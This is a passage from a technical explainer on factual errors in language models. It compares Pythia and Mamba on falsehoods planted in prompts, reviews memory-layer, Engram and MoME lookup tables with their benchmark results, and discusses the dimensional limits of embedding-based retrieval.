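A second test used 111 easier facts, such as capitals and chemical symbols. The models answered first without any text, then from short texts that contained a false version of the fact, in six arrangements for each fact.

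| Size (Pythia / Mamba) | Facts known without a text, of 111 | Falsehoods repeated, of 666 |
|---|---|---|
| 160M / 130M | 5 / 15 | 312 / 271 |
| 410M / 370M | 41 / 54 | 646 / 427 |
| 1B / 790M | 27 / 97 | 653 / 542 |
| 1.4B / 1.4B | 83 / 105 | 648 / 186 |
| 2.8B / 2.8B | 95 / 103 | 650 / 566 |

Mamba recalled more of the easier facts at every size, so recall wasn't the same after all. Stored knowledge can't be the only reason, since the 1-billion-parameter Pythia model did worse than a smaller one.

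Pythia also repeated the planted falsehood more often than Mamba at every size. When the researchers counted only facts that both models could recall, the difference remained in all but the smallest pair, which often couldn't read the planted line. The larger Mamba models could usually read a planted line when they had no other source for the answer, though at 2.8 billion parameters this check rests on eight facts. Mamba repeated the falsehood least often when the stored association was probably strong. In the longer texts, the four larger models together repeated 35 per cent of false authors and 67 per cent of false capitals.

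The researchers put these wrong answers in the prompt, so low rank, limited bits and training frequency didn't produce them. The models that repeated them were also partly following instructions, since the instruction in two worked examples was to answer only from the text. The test therefore shows how the two designs resolve a conflict between the prompt and memory, but not whether stored facts interfere less in one of them.

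A test of interference would need to compare the two models' wrong answers on questions that both sometimes get right. If both gave the same wrong answers, the most likely cause would be their shared training data. Sadi and colleagues also propose a test for frequency but haven't run it. They would cut the prompt down to a bare question, reword it several times and check whether the model keeps giving the more common of the competing answers.

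## Models given a separate lookup table

If models give false answers because unrelated facts share the same matrices, a model that can store facts in separate rows of a large table should give fewer. The improvement should be larger on factual questions than on other tasks, and it should extend to rare facts, which have the weakest signal. Several recent designs can be used to test this. They read only a few rows out of millions for each token, so the table can grow much larger while the computation per token hardly changes. (Ravfogel and colleagues note that an ordinary embedding table works this way too.) But a larger table also adds parameters, and therefore bits of storage, so a fair comparison needs a model with the same number of parameters placed elsewhere.

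### Finding a few rows among a million

*Memory Layers at Scale* (Berges, Oğuz and colleagues, 2024) replaced up to three of a transformer's MLPs with memory layers that share one table of keys and values. A memory layer turns the token's current vector into a query and finds the k keys that have the highest dot products with it. It then adds up their values, weighted by a softmax over those dot products. The keys and values are trained weights, whereas attention computes its keys and values from the text.

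With a million keys of 1,024 numbers each, a full search would take about a billion multiplications per token. The layer avoids this with product keys, a method from *Large Memory Layers with Product Keys* (2019). The layer has two lists of 1,024 half-keys, and each pair of half-keys, one from each list, is the key to one row, which gives 1,024 × 1,024 rows, or about a million. The layer cuts the query in half, scores each half against its own list and keeps the k best half-keys from each. It then adds the scores for all k² pairs and keeps the k pairs with the highest sums.

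This takes about a million multiplications and finds the same rows as a full search, because if a row's first half-key isn't among the k best, pairing each of those k with the row's second half-key gives k other rows that score higher.

The table compares models that have the same 1.3-billion-parameter base, use nearly the same computation per token and were trained on a trillion tokens. PEER uses the same search but builds a small MLP from what it finds. Llama 2 7B, an ordinary model, took about ten times as much computation to train.

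| Model | Total parameters | Natural Questions | TriviaQA | PIQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No table | 1.3 billion | 7.8 | 32.6 | 72.7 |
| Mixture of experts | 3.5 billion | 8.1 | 31.5 | 73.7 |
| PEER | 3.6 billion | 12.3 | 42.5 | 73.3 |
| Memory, 1 million rows | 3.4 billion | 13.7 | 42.9 | 75.4 |
| Memory, 64 million rows | 139 billion | 20.8 | 62.1 | 77.3 |
| Llama 2 7B | 7 billion | 25.1 | 64.0 | 78.4 |

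Natural Questions and TriviaQA test factual recall, and PIQA tests common sense about physical objects. At roughly equal size, the memory model beat the mixture of experts by 11 points on TriviaQA and by less than 2 on PIQA, as the explanation predicts. But the mixture of experts looks like a weak baseline. It did worse on TriviaQA than the model with no table and little more than a third as many parameters. Berges and colleagues also assigned tokens to experts by one rule in training and another in testing, which may have lowered its scores.

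Adding rows to the lookup table helped, but by less each time. Going from 4 to 16 million rows raised the TriviaQA score by 7.5 points, and going from 16 to 64 million raised it by 3.5. The largest model had about 20 times as many parameters as Llama 2 7B but scored lower on all three tests. Extra rows can't help with facts that the model has seen too rarely to learn.

An 8-billion-parameter model with a 64-billion-parameter table again gained most on knowledge after a trillion tokens of training. Its TriviaQA score was 68.2, compared with 63.6 without the table, and its score on MMLU, a broad set of exam questions, was 63.0, compared with 59.7. Scores rose by about 2 points on one coding test and fell by 2 on another. The only baseline was the 8-billion-parameter model without a table, so the comparison doesn't separate the effect of the design from that of the added parameters. None of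 these tests records which wrong answers the models gave. Berges and colleagues mention fewer hallucinations only as a hope for future work.

*MIDUS* (2025) gives each attention head its own keys, and *UltraMemV2* (2025) scales a related memory network to 120 billion parameters.

### Looking up short phrases

Cheng, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Memory via Scalable Lookup*, use the text itself as the address. Their module, Engram, carries out these steps at each position:

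1. Merge tokens that differ only in details such as capital letters or a leading space. This shrinks a vocabulary of 128,000 by 23 per cent.
2. Take the last two tokens and the last three, such as "of Wales" and "Princess of Wales".
3. Apply eight hash functions to each sequence. Each function gives the number of one row in its own table.
4. Join all these rows end to end into one vector, and compute a key k and a value v from it.
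5. Compute a gate α = σ(h·k/√d), where h is the current vector in the residual stream and both h and k are rescaled to a standard size. Add αv to the stream, along with a small correction that draws on nearby positions.

The gate can block a row that doesn't fit the context. Because the addresses depend only on the text, a computer can fetch the rows in advance from ordinary memory instead of keeping them on the GPU. A table of 100 billion parameters slowed two test models by less than 3 per cent.

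Cheng and colleagues ran a stricter comparison, keeping total parameters, active parameters and training data the same with and without the table. Their baseline was a mixture of experts with 26.7 billion parameters, of which 3.8 billion were active for each token. To make room for a table of 5.7 billion parameters, read at layers 2 and 15, they cut the number of selectable experts per layer from 72 to 55.

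| Test | Mixture of experts | With Engram | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA (facts) | 48.8 | 50.7 | +1.9 |
| PopQA (facts, many of them obscure) | 19.2 | 19.4 | +0.2 |
| MMLU (exam questions) | 57.4 | 60.4 | +3.0 |
| ARC-Challenge (science questions) | 70.1 | 73.8 | +3.7 |
| BBH (reasoning) | 50.9 | 55.9 | +5.0 |
| MATH (mathematics) | 28.3 | 30.7 | +2.4 |

Contrary to the prediction, the table removed about 10 per cent of the errors on BBH but only 4 per cent on TriviaQA. On PopQA, the model with the table answered about 29 more of the 14,267 questions correctly, a gain too small to distinguish from chance. If interference in shared matrices were the main reason models miss rare facts, PopQA should have improved much more.

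A limit on how many bits the parameters can store fits better, since both models had the same number of parameters. When Cheng and colleagues enlarged the table to 18.5 billion parameters without removing more experts, the PopQA score rose to 21.2. But the baseline also uses only some of its weights for each token, so its experts may already store many facts separately. The comparison is therefore between two kinds of sparse storage, and interference could still matter in a model that has neither.

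Cheng and colleagues attribute the gains on reasoning to Engram's lookups, which free layers for other work. An ordinary model can take about six layers to work out that "Diana, Princess of Wales" is one person. With Engram, a lookup does part of this work, and the vectors at layer 5 most resemble those at about layer 12 of the baseline. The experts were still needed. In smaller models, the loss was lowest when the table took 20 to 25 per cent of the parameters that are inactive for any one token, and the benefit had disappeared at about 60 per cent.

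Cheng and colleagues also switched off the table in the trained model. Scores fell to between 29 and 44 per cent of their original level on factual questions, and to between 81 and 93 per cent on reading comprehension. They conclude that the table is the main store of facts. But the rest of the network had learned to rely on the table for recognising names, so without it the network may have lost access to facts still held in its other weights. Reading comprehension would suffer less from this because the answers are in the text.

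### Where facts can still interfere

A vocabulary of 128,000 tokens allows about 16 billion two-token sequences, far more than the table has rows, so different phrases have to share rows. Using eight hash functions reduces the interference, as in a Bloom filter. Two phrases that collide under one function usually get different rows from the other seven, so they share only an eighth of what the table returns. The table also returns rows for phrases it has never stored, so the bit limit on telling facts from falsehoods still applies.

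In *A Collision-Free Hot-Tier Extension for Engram-Style Conditional Memory*, Lin (2026) tested whether collisions matter in a small model. Lin gave each of the 100,000 most frequent two-token sequences its own row, did the same for three-token sequences, and shrank the rest of the table to keep the number of parameters equal. The average loss over three runs was 4.480 with this change and 4.481 without it, a difference far smaller than the variation between runs. Lin suggests that collisions may even help by discouraging overfitting. However, the model trained on only about 82 million tokens, the loss covers all text and not just facts, and rare phrases still collided.

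A fixed string is also a poor cue for many facts. If every word and punctuation mark is one token, "The capital of France is" contains the sequence "capital of France", and the table's rows for that sequence could store Paris. "France, whose capital is" has the same answer, but no two or three neighbouring tokens in it include both "France" and "capital". The rest of the network then has to combine the subject and the relation, as it would without the table.

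Words with several meanings cause the opposite problem, because unrelated facts share one cue. *MoME* (Li, Sigal and Liao, 2026) gives each token several rows and uses the current context to select among them, so that "python" can lead to different rows for the language and the snake. The paper compares this with a table that returns the same rows for a token in every context. In small models, the fixed table lowered the loss from 0.8785 to 0.8633 bits per byte of text. Selecting rows by context, with the same number of parameters, lowered it to 0.8621, or to 0.8610 when similar tokens also shared rows. Confusion between meanings therefore seems to make a fixed table less effective, but the effect is much smaller than the table's overall benefit. These figures, too, are for text in general.

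With product keys, the network computes the query from context, so the lookup doesn't depend on exact wording. But similar questions can produce similar queries and select the same rows. Shared half-keys also tie the rows' scores together, as the parallelogram of "king", "queen", "man" and "woman" did in the output layer. If a question needs the rows with half-keys (a, b) and (c, d), then (a, d) or (c, b) scores at least as high as the lower-scoring of the two needed rows.

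The keys also have few dimensions compared with the number of rows, though random half-keys would still be easy to tell apart. With 8,192 half-keys in 512 dimensions, enough for 64 million rows, a query equal to one half-key would score 1 with it and typically at most about 0.2 with any other. The network may not produce queries that match a half-key so closely. In a smaller model, widening the full keys from 256 to 2,048 dimensions lowered the loss on TriviaQA answers from 8.34 to 7.83. Narrow keys may make the network confuse rows, but wider keys also add parameters to the rest of the layer, which could explain the improvement.

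### Retrieving a passage instead

A model can also look up facts in documents instead of storing them in its weights. Usually, an embedding model turns every passage into a vector in advance, then turns the question into a vector too. The system retrieves the passages whose vectors have the highest dot products with the question's vector. If it retrieves the wrong passage, the language model may repeat its contents, as the Pythia and Mamba models repeated planted falsehoods.

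Weller, Boratko and colleagues (2025), in *On the Theoretical Limitations of Embedding-Based Retrieval*, prove a limit on this selection. Suppose that for every possible set of k out of n documents, some query must score those k at least 2γ above all others. If all vectors have length 1 and d dimensions, then

C(n, k) ≤ (1 + 1/γ)^d,

where C(n, k) is the number of such sets. To see why, take two sets and a document that belongs only to each. The two queries must rank these documents in opposite orders by at least 2γ, which forces the queries themselves to be at least 2γ apart. Only a limited number of points that far apart fit on a sphere in d dimensions. For a million documents and γ = 0.1, the bound requires at least 12 dimensions for pairs and 425 for sets of 100.

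Bangachev, Bresler and colleagues (2026), in *Is Dimensionality a Barrier for Retrieval Models?*, show that small sets need few dimensions. For sets of k documents, 2k + 1 dimensions are enough if any positive margin will do, however many documents there are in total. The largest possible margin γ is about 1/(2√k), so γ = 0.1 is impossible for sets of 100 in any number of dimensions. A margin of order 1/√k takes a number of dimensions proportional to k·log(n/k), where n is the total number of documents. A factual question usually has only a few right passages, and embedding models commonly have about a thousand dimensions.

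Yet existing single-vector models fail on simple questions. Weller and colleagues built a test called LIMIT from 50,000 short descriptions of what people like, with questions such as "Who likes apples?" that each have two right documents. Single-vector models barely found 20 per cent of the right documents, even when they could return 100 documents per question. A smaller version of the test has only the 46 documents that answer at least one question. Vectors optimised directly for this version needed just 12 dimensions, but real models with far more still failed, so too few dimensions can't be the whole reason. Keyword search was almost perfect on the full test, but its score on the small version fell by 89 per cent when synonyms replaced the words in the documents.

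Wikum, Mishra and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Query Encoders Can Be Hard*, separated the two possible causes on 20 datasets. They left the document vectors unchanged and used the known right documents to search for the best possible vector for each question. On nearly every dataset, these vectors could retrieve at least 95 per cent of the right documents, while the trained models that turn questions into vectors rarely reached 50 per cent. On BRIGHT, a set of questions that require reasoning, a fine-tuned model with 4 billion parameters retrieved 98 per cent of the right documents for its training questions but only 25 per cent for new ones. The document vectors allowed accurate retrieval, but the model hadn't learned to produce the right queries. Memory layers with product keys also have to learn their queries, so they may have the same weakness.

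More dimensions still help in practice. In *Scaling Laws for Embedding Dimension in Information Retrieval*, Killingback, Rafiee and colleagues (2026) varied the embedding dimension from 1/16 to 16 times a model's internal width. On questions like those in training, the error fell as a power law as the dimension grew, with diminishing returns. On some other tasks, larger dimensions made results worse.

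Giving each text several vectors, typically one per token, can avoid both problems. A fine-tuned multi-vector model retrieved 99.8 per cent of the right documents for new LIMIT questions, compared with 6.8 per cent for the single-vector model with 4 billion parameters. In *Retrieval Needs Multivectors*, Garg and Shiragur (2026) construct tasks that require exponentially large single vectors but can be solved using several vectors of moderate total size. Single vectors with 2k + 1 dimensions can always rank k right documents first, so these tasks must include questions with a vast number of right documents, unlike a question about the capital of France.
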